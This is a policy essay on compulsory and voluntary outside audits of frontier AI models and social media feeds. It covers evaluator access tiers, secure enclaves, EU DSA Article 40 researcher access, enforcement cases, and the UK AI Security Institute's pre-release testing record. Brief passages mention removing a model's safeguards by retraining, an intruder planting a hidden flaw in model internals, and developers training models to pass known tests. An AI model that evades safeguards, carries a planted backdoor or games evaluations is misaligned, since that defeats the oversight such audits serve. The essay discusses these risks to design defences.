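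But knowledge is harder to guard than files, because an auditor who studies one developer's training methods cannot forget them before visiting a competitor. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this risk capability reconstruction, meaning that somebody learns enough about the process to build a similar model. They rate the risk as high when auditors can access training data and low when they can only put questions to a model. They suggest remedies such as non-compete clauses and limiting each auditor's access to what the task requires. Because there are few frontier developers and few qualified auditors, strict non-compete clauses could leave some developers with nobody to audit them.

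### Theft through the auditor

A model's weights are computer files. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. Each additional person with access to the weights creates another opportunity for theft, and a compulsory scheme would oblige a developer to take that risk even if it doubted the auditor's security.

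Hurel and her co-authors examined this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from AI developers. In one of their examples, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had released the model for research rather than for an audit, and many of the other examples do not involve evaluators. Hurel and her colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical and that their severity ratings are only indicative.

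They use three tiers of access, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and match the risks with controls:

| Tier | What the evaluator gets | A risk, with its rating | A control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and basic documentation | Imitating the model by training another on its answers: medium | Limits on queries, and review of query patterns |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities, and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's data | Removing safeguards through retraining: high | Retraining only inside an isolated environment |
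| AL3 | Full access to weights, training data and internal findings | Direct theft of the weights: high | Secure enclaves and environments that block export |

Even limiting auditors to AL1, the lowest tier, carries some risk. The riskiest kind of access, in their assessment, is permission to alter a model's internals, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that affects everyone who later uses that version. Auditors rarely need to alter the version the company will release, and can work on a separate copy.

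A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer's hardware. The developer loads encrypted model weights into it, the evaluator sends in encrypted tests, and the hardware decrypts both only inside the enclave. Only the agreed results leave the enclave. The hardware can also issue a signed record of the software it ran, which lets each side check that the other has not swapped the program. Hiding the tests from the developer can protect the evaluator too, since a developer that sees the questions could train its next model to pass them.

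An environment that blocks export lets the evaluator run experiments on the model but not take it away. A limit on outgoing data makes this easier to enforce, because the weights are far larger than the test results. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. If the environment lets out one gigabyte a day, smuggling out the weights would take about five and a half years. Compression would shorten this, but the smuggler would still have to go unnoticed for a long time.

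People and passwords need controls as well. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, hardware keys, logs of each session, and credentials that expire automatically when the evaluation ends. Automatic expiry addresses a worry that also arises with encryption. Johnson and Kertai oppose special access for the police to encrypted messages because criminals could exploit it too. A permanent back door in a messaging service puts all its users at risk all the time. An auditor's access can be temporary and confined to one place, but it starts to resemble a back door if nobody closes the account afterwards.

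These measures may prevent evaluators from using their own tools, and a developer that runs the secure environment may be able to watch them work. Deep voluntary access would require the same measures, so the security objection is mostly about how to grant access rather than whether the law should require it. Compulsion does add one difficulty, because a developer might have to admit an auditor whose security it considers poor. A law could deal with that by making auditors pass a security assessment first, a step that Hurel and colleagues also suggest.

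### Computing on data that stays with the company

An auditor of a feed usually wants records of what the platform showed to whom, and these reveal a good deal about users' politics, health and private lives. Remote-query software lets an outsider calculate things from such records without receiving a copy. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The company keeps the real data on its own server and gives the researcher a fake dataset with the same columns.
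2. The researcher writes and tests the analysis on the fake data.
3. The researcher submits the code, and the company checks that it will not reveal anything private.
4. The approved code runs on the real data, inside the company.
5. The researcher receives only the result, such as the share of recommendations to new users that led to extremist videos.

The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and campaigners formed after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, supported a pilot of this method at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, to study the services' recommendation data. The pilot is evidence that outsiders can study a feed without being handed users' records.

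Results can still leak personal data. If a researcher asks how many extremist videos a group of 1,000 users watched and gets 4,210, then asks about the same group without one woman and gets 4,198, subtraction shows that she watched 12. The software or the reviewer therefore has to check queries in combination, refuse those about very small groups, or add a little random noise to each answer. Noise of around 50 videos either way would hide her 12 and barely affect the total.

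The third step gives the company a veto. This matters little when the company has volunteered, but one with something to hide could reject an awkward query on privacy grounds or leave some records off the server. Under a compulsory scheme, someone other than the company would need to settle disputes over queries, and an auditor would have to check that the data was complete. LinkedIn and Dailymotion agreed to take part, so their pilot is evidence that the method works with a willing company.

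### Delay and cost

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. If a thorough audit costs £500,000, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns £1 billion and 10% for one that earns £5 million. A rule that applied to every company could therefore protect the large companies it was meant to restrain, because their smaller competitors cannot afford the audits.

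Legislators usually answer this with a threshold. The DSA's audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Kids Online Safety Act would also exempt smaller platforms. Thresholds are harder to set for frontier models, because a small company can produce a very capable one. Still, a company that can afford to train a frontier model can generally afford an audit.

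Delay is the more serious complaint. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is nearly the whole interval between releases for a developer that updates its model every month. The wait would also delay improvements, including repairs to safeguards. A sensible law would let urgent fixes go out at once and reserve the full examination for substantially new models. Auditors could also start on an earlier version while the developer runs its own tests, but they would then have to check that the finished model behaved the same way.

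Testing before release is meant to cause some delay, so that the developer has time to fix any serious fault the examiner finds. A rule that covers every developer at least stops competitors from skipping the same wait.

### Immature standards

The most persuasive objection seems to be that a law requiring companies to pass an audit must define passing, and hardly any definition exists for frontier models. When Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026, there was no international standard even for giving outsiders access, and experts disagreed about the minimum an evaluator needs. If Parliament picked a test now, developers would optimise for it, and it might remain in force long after researchers had found a better one. Voluntary testers can abandon a poor method soon after they discover its faults.

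But the objection applies mainly to certification. A duty to let examiners in and publish what they find needs much less agreement. An examiner could report that a model gave usable help with 14 of 200 harmful tasks, describe the tasks in general terms, and leave others to debate whether 14 is too many. Such reports would also help people work out a reasonable standard. Writing the standards first would be hard, because developers hold much of the evidence needed.

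Without agreed thresholds, a regulator with the power to halt a launch would have to rely on judgement, and a company could fairly complain that it had no way of knowing the rule in advance.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have challenged disclosure laws on this ground, with some success.

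A California law of 2022 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The company that owns X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held in September 2024 that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. They forced a company to give its opinion on contentious subjects, unlike a rule that makes a manufacturer list its ingredients. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

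A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had found that California probably could not use its children's online safety law to require companies to assess and report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. That requirement closely resembles the yearly report on risks to minors in the Kids Online Safety Act, so the ruling suggests that disclosure rules may not be easy to defend in court.

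American courts are more tolerant of laws that require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a test the Supreme Court set out in a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising. An audit law would therefore be safer in court if it required measurements, such as how often a feed recommended dieting videos to accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and did not require the company to say whether the videos were harmful. The auditor could publish its opinions under its own name. Audit requirements for frontier models may be easier still to defend, because whether a model can break into a computer network looks more like a fact about a product than a view about politics, though this is not yet settled law.

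None of this binds the British Parliament, but it affects whether Britain could expect American legislators to pass a matching law.

### A pass mistaken for proof of safety

Financial audits can give false assurance. The accountancy firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. Investors who relied on those approvals may have been worse off than if they had known that nobody had checked the accounts properly.

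Tests of AI models can mislead people into thinking a safeguard works, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 harmful requests at random from those that users might make, and the model refuses all of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, because a model that failed that often would have a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000 (0.997 to the power of 1,000). If users make a million such requests a month, that could mean 3,000 harmful answers a month. Attackers also keep trying until something works and then tell each other, rather than picking requests at random.

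Voluntary tests have the same weakness, and companies can advertise them too. But a compulsory audit looks official, and a company that passes one might cite it in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. The law could reduce this danger by stating that a pass is no defence if the company knew, or should have known, about a fault. It could also make auditors publish the failure rate that their tests could not exclude. A finding such as "No failures found, but up to three in 1,000 remain possible" is more informative than a certificate, though less useful for marketing.

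## The case for researchers whom the firm neither hires nor chooses

Some supporters of outside scrutiny think that compulsory audits give too much of the work to the wrong people, and they want independent researchers to have access as well. *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* is a leading statement of this view. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European non-profits that investigate platforms' algorithms, published it while the European Commission was drafting the detailed rules for the DSA's yearly audits.

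Those audits check whether a platform's risk assessment and its response to the risks comply with the law. The platform writes the assessment, so the auditor starts from a list of harms the company has already thought of. A good auditor may notice a gap in the list, but has little reason to spend weeks looking for harms nobody has mentioned. Outside researchers often start instead with something odd that happened to users.

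*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how researchers at two Dutch universities came to suspect, after Romania's 2024 presidential election, that hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok had unfairly amplified some candidates. An auditor could correctly report that TikTok had a policy on political advertising without asking who was paying the influencers.

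It also helps to have several teams looking. Suppose eight teams study a platform separately, and each has a 25% chance of noticing a particular unlisted harm. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. Real teams read the same news and use similar methods, so the true chance would be lower, but eight teams would still do better than one.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics call auditing by these outside researchers "adversarial". The researchers have no contract with the platform and so less reason to please it. The two groups also warn that the big consultancies likely to win the audit contracts often lack expertise in human rights. They would still keep commissioned audits, but they asked the Commission to have the paid auditors consider outsiders' evidence and to let vetted researchers read unredacted audit reports. They also asked for outside researchers to receive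 funding that does not depend on the platforms.

### Patchy, slow and hard to compare

Independent researchers choose their own topics, so they study what interests them, what they can get data on and what a funder will support. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described large gaps in the evidence. Most of what researchers know concerns very active and visible users, and they know much less about search engines than about social media.

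The results are also hard to compare. If one team finds that 8% of the videos on one app were about dieting and another finds 3% on a rival app, the difference may be because the first team registered its accounts as 13-year-old girls and the second as adults. A yearly audit with a fixed method would avoid this problem. Its results would also be published on a known date, whereas an academic paper can take a year or more to appear, by which time the platform may have changed its feed several times.

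Having more teams also means more false alarms. If each of the eight teams has a 5% chance of reporting a harm that isn't there, the chance of at least one false report is about 34%. Other researchers can correct the mistake, but only if they can get the same data.

Giving outside researchers access to data can also put users' privacy at risk. An app built by a Cambridge University psychologist collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained much of it. According to Bruns, platforms fought broad access under the DSA by arguing that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although the same platforms regularly sell such data. That makes the platforms look inconsistent, but users would still be harmed if a university leaked their viewing histories.

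These are good reasons not to rely on independent research alone, but weaker reasons to refuse access, since a harm that outsiders discover this year can go on the auditors' list next year. Patchiness even has an advantage, because a company cannot prepare for a question nobody has asked before as easily as for a test it knows in advance.

### How Article 40 works

The EU deals with the privacy problem by putting a public authority between the researcher and the platform. Article 40 of the DSA creates two routes. Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts, but a national regulator has to vet them before they can get anything else. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, tells applicants in its guide *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that they must consider whether public data would be enough before they try the second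 route.

Applicants for non-public data have to meet seven conditions. They must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the request is necessary and proportionate
- study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, or the measures against them
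- commit to publishing their results free of charge

A research organisation here means a university or another body whose main purpose is scientific research. A campaign group may therefore need a university partner, although non-profit groups can use the public-data route without one.

The rest of the procedure comes from Article 40 and from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which took effect that October:

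1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
2. That regulator has 80 working days to approve the request or explain its refusal, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" setting out how and by when to provide the data, and publishes a summary.
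4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
5. A platform that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The two sides get 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. The regulator can decline to take part.
6. If they reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

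If every stage runs to its limit, this takes nearly eight months, without counting extensions or court cases.

According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a platform can ask for changes to a data request only if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. In both cases it has to propose another way of meeting the request. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work in a secure computing environment. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* notes that a platform based in Ireland may have to bring a separate appeal under Irish law if it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

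The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data behind personalised recommendations, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a platform gives a new version of a feature to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. If teenagers in a large test group watch 20 minutes more a night than the others, the new version almost certainly caused the difference. Outsiders who see only public posts cannot run that experiment. Researchers could also learn from the records what the company knew before it launched the feature.

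But researchers have to know what data to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, which Bruns describes as superficial so far. Applicants therefore partly have to guess what a company holds.

The same route now covers at least one AI service. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules in 2026. Researchers can therefore apply for OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT and what it shows them. But none of the Commission's examples resembles a model's weights, so Article 40 is unlikely to give anyone white-box access to a frontier model.

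### Forty-nine applications

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official confirmed in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, Bruns recorded that regulators had still not approved any applications for non-public data.

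Goanta and Iamnitchi's team submitted its request about the Romanian election on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and was refused on 19 February 2026. The request failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority, which made the decision. The team had applied in the Netherlands and assumed that Dutch administrative law would cover it.

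They blame themselves for much of this, since they applied before the regulators had published guidance and treated the form like a grant application. They now think a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer should be involved from the start. They also defend the heavy burden of proof, given how sensitive the data is. The result is still discouraging, given that two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

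Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, which was the deciding authority for 15 of the 25 services that the rules covered in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The delays so far have come from vetting rather than from platforms' objections. Nobody can yet tell how hard the platforms will fight an approved request.

### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

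The public-data route is older, and the Commission has begun to enforce it. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports that researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalling platforms and poor-quality data in the route's first year.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Two of the three breaches concerned misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate archive of advertisements, and the third concerned researchers' access to data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer collect public data independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days, until about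 mid-April 2026, to put this right. It challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

Meta and TikTok have faced milder consequences so far. In October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* records their replies. Meta denied any breach and said it had already improved its tools. TikTok said that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and asked regulators to clarify which should prevail.

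TikTok has a point. The Commission's 2025 rules state that the DSA gives platforms the legal basis they need to share personal data in response to vetted requests, but those rules do not cover the public-data route, which is the one in dispute.

Scott reports that by 9 December 2026 the Commission had imposed DSA fines totalling €870 million, all on X, AliExpress and Temu. So more than 13 months after the preliminary findings, Meta and TikTok had not been fined under the DSA, and X had not been fined a second time. A case can also end without a fine if the company makes binding commitments, as AliExpress did over researchers' access to public data.

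Scott also reports that senior officials have told campaign groups to expect a smaller role in individual cases, because the Commission wants to do more investigating itself as it prepares for court appeals. If that happens, outsiders will have a legal right to data but less influence over what the Commission does with their findings.

### Britain's regulator and Britain's researchers

In Britain the regulator has strong powers, but researchers have almost none. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can demand information from a platform, including live demonstrations of its algorithms and the results of tests that Ofcom specifies. It can also appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert, to report on a possible breach, or require the platform to appoint one. The platform pays in either case. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide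 revenue, whichever is higher.

A skilled-person report is close to a compulsory audit by an outside expert. But Ofcom decides when to ask for one, and it has no general duty to publish the result. These powers also do not help a university team investigate a question that Ofcom has not thought to ask.

The Act also required Ofcom to study researchers' access to information from platforms. Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) offered the government three options: clearer guidance on what the law already allows, new duties on platforms, or an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers. MLex's *Platforms to provide researchers with better access to data under UK proposal* (2025) describes three possible forms for the intermediary. It could pass researchers' requests to the platforms, which would keep the data; vet researchers and approve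 their requests; or store the data itself. Storing the data would make the intermediary least dependent on the platforms' cooperation, but would also make it a very attractive target for hackers.

By then, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had given ministers the power to make regulations requiring platforms to provide information for independent research into online safety. Its section *Information for research about online safety matters* defines independent research as research not carried out on a platform's behalf. Ofcom could run the scheme, or the government could set up a new body to do so.

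The government does not appear to have made the regulations. In September, Boutopoulou (2026) wrote in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the government still had to settle the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a report by a taskforce of British academics, who concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

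The taskforce recommends starting with measures that need no new institution. Regulators could say more clearly when researchers may scrape public pages, and Parliament could later add a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who follow set rules from legal action. Users could also donate their own data, since British law already entitles them to a copy. Neither scraping nor donated data would reveal a platform's internal tests, so the taskforce also wants an intermediary, set up in stages.

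### Closed tools, lawsuits and visas

Platforms have reduced researchers' voluntary access to data while legislators have been designing compulsory access. X ended free access to its research data feed in 2023, as Boutopoulou recounts. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok offers a research tool, but Goanta and Iamnitchi call it incomplete and buggy.

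X has resisted outsiders most strongly. In July 2025 prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal investigation into whether somebody had manipulated X's algorithm, including for foreign interference. X said the prosecutors had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on every user's posts so that experts could analyse them. It refused, called the investigation politically motivated and said it had a legal right not to comply.

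X complained more specifically about the experts. It named David Chavalarias, a mathematician who had led a campaign to help people leave X, and Maziyar Panahi, who had worked with him on earlier research. Panahi denied having any part in the investigation.

The objection to Chavalarias is reasonable. A researcher who is publicly urging people to leave a platform may be fair, but readers who disagree with the findings will have an easy excuse to ignore them. Article 40 would not exclude such a person, because it requires independence from commercial interests but not from political ones. The obvious remedy is to appoint somebody else. But X objected to the whole investigation, so a different expert would probably not have satisfied it. French police searched its Paris offices in February 2026.

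X has also sued its critics. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California, partly for scraping posts in breach of X's terms. The campaign group had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. The judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, an American campaign group that had published screenshots of big companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manufactured these pairings by following only extremist accounts and large brands, then refreshing the feed until the advertisements appeared.

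If X was right about that, the screenshots showed that the pairings were possible but not that ordinary users often saw them. That is a serious criticism of the method, and X could have made it by publishing its own figures on how often such pairings occurred, which would have cost much less than a lawsuit. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 while it fought several legal battles, and a small research group might well decide to study a company that is less likely to sue.

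Since December 2025 European campaigners have also had to consider how the US government might react to their work. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, who lived in the United States as a permanent resident, sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

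## Do firms give access without a legal duty? The UK record, 2023 to 2026

AISI's history is the best available test of whether companies will open their models to outsiders when no law requires it. AISI has wanted early access since 2023 but has never had the power to demand it. After a slow start, a few developers shared their models regularly until the US government intervened in September 2026. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and the companies' own announcements, so it helps to note who promised, reported or confirmed each thing.

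### The promises of 2023

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in the spring of 2023 and later named it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told an industry conference in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

That wording commits companies to less than it seems to. "Early" suggests access before the public gets a model, but "or priority" would let a company meet the commitment by putting British researchers ahead of other users for a model already on sale. A company could also give access for research without allowing a test that could affect the launch.

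Sunak announced a broader promise on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AI companies and friendly governments would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released", under what he called a "landmark agreement". The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Sunak said they had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the Taskforce, which now became AISI.

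The government's written announcement was vaguer. In it, the two sides acknowledged that each had "a crucial role to play" in testing future models, before and after deployment. That role included "collaborating on testing" for capabilities that could harm national security, safety or society. The summit's document on testing was a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a discussion and not a contract.

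The Bletchley announcement set no notice period, level of access or penalty, so a company could claim to have collaborated whether it gave AISI a model for one afternoon or for a month. An enforceable promise would have needed much more detail. For example, it might have required a developer to give AISI every model above a certain size at least 20 working days before launch, with a stated level of access, and to postpone the launch if it delivered late.

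### The complaints of early 2024

In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the companies wanted AISI to explain which tests it was running, how long these would take and what would happen if it found a risk. People close to the companies also pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a launch because of AISI's findings.

The questions were fair, because AISI was three months old and still working out its methods, and a developer with a launch date needs to know how long a test will take.

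In April Politico reported that several of the companies had not given AISI any access before release. Four people close to the matter said that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let AISI test the new models they were about to launch. Anthropic had launched its latest models in March and had not yet let AISI test a model before release. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company was working with AISI on how to do such tests, but called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

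Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected on principle. He did not want AI companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute.

Clegg's concern about duplication was reasonable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have set up organisations like AISI. If all eleven organisations tested a model for two weeks each, one after another, the launch would have to wait 22 weeks. But they could test at the same time, or one could share its results with the rest, and only a handful of them existed in April 2024. Meta was also poorly placed to make the argument because it let people download its models, and a developer cannot get downloaded copies back if a tester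 finds a fault after the launch.

It is unclear whether the companies broke a promise, because nobody has published an agreement with specific terms that they violated. But neither Clegg nor Clark seems to have used the obvious defence, that their company had never agreed to pre-release testing. The companies probably gave ministers an informal commitment and left the details for later. If so, they ignored the spirit of it for several months, which was easy to do because the commitment was vague.

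### How access widened

Britain and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024 to cooperate on testing. That June, Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and AISI shared its results with the American institute, so both governments could use one set of tests. This addressed Clegg's concern in practice, though more than seven months after Bletchley. Late in 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

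New agreements in this period were still not binding. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their "home governments". For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that means the US government, so the commitments gave Britain no particular claim to access their models.

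The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Such memoranda are statements of intent and normally create no legal duty. The AI Security Institute also expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum.

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google, which was on good terms with AISI, of breaking its Seoul promises by launching Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text was loose enough to allow this disagreement.

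Narayan declined in January 2026 to list the developers that shared models with AISI, but on 8 July he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to MPs. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the access covered their "recent core frontier models". Under that description, a company could still hold back a minor product or a model it uses only internally.

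These are the same three companies that Sunak named in June 2023. Narayan did not mention Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Mistral, although all four were on the Bletchley list. They may have shared models confidentially, and some had nothing as capable to share. Still, the voluntary system seems to have worked best with the companies that were willing from the start, and there is little public evidence that it led the others to give access.

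Voluntary access worked for about two years with three of the world's leading developers. AISI started with almost no pre-release access and gained access to their models without a statute. Developers that share a model get free testing by specialists and can tell customers that a government institute has examined the product.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model. Just over a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test before launch, though it had given comparable American organisations access. AISI could not test the model afterwards as a paying customer because it was not on general sale.

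Anthropic gave no public reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. In private, however, British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models.

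Other commentators disagreed about what had gone wrong. Miles Brundage of AVERI called it a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, leaving AISI out meant forgoing some of the most capable testing available. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights over AI, argued that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought a British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious".

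On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

An unnamed senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first, which Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports, was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding security flaws in software could find them in American government networks, and it is sensible to fix them before more people get the model.

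But AISI is part of an allied government, and it has far fewer testers than a model has customers. The security argument is therefore a better reason to make AISI wait briefly than to deny it access until after launch.

The official's second reason was "because they're American companies", which concerns who should come first and has little to do with security. The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so the policy, if it existed, had not always prevented British testing before release. Perhaps American testers had finished with that model early enough for AISI to test it too.

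Going second can still leave AISI with too little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch and American officials spend three of them testing it. AISI then has one week, and Charnock and colleagues think that is often too short to find more than the obvious vulnerabilities. If the Americans use all four weeks, AISI can't test the model before launch unless the developer postpones it.

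Stan reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the White House request is less direct, coming from Politico's sources and an unnamed British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

It is also unclear whether AISI saw the three models launched on 22 September before their release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had kept from AISI, but neither company confirmed this when he asked.

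### Was Mythos 5.1 a first?

The *Financial Times* called it the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, but the known cases only partly support that claim.

| Model | Launched | Did AISI test it before launch? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 | March 2024 | No | Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | Yes | AISI |
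| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September 2026 | Yes | The Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | The *Financial Times*; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unclear | Politico reported the White House request, but the companies confirmed nothing |

Claude 3 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, four months after Bletchley. If Politico was right that AISI did not test it before launch, Mythos 5.1 was not the first major model to be released without AISI testing. The newspaper may have meant the first since pre-release testing became routine in mid-2024. That is more plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it because the government does not publish a list of the models AISI has tested. The claim also depends on which developers count as major. If Meta does, supporting the claim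 would require evidence that Meta had been sharing its models with AISI.

In September, a company that had regularly shared its models did not share one of its most powerful. In early 2024, by contrast, AISI's partners had not yet started to cooperate properly. The September lapse is more worrying because unfamiliarity with the procedures cannot explain it.

### How far the reluctance was the firms' own

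In early 2024 companies were reluctant to give the UK access mostly for their own reasons. Their stated objections were about time, difficulty and duplicated work. There is no sign that the US government was telling them to keep the UK out, and it signed the testing agreement with the UK that April.

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the US government influenced who got access to models. In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. The US government therefore had some say over who got the model at least three weeks before Politico reported the request.

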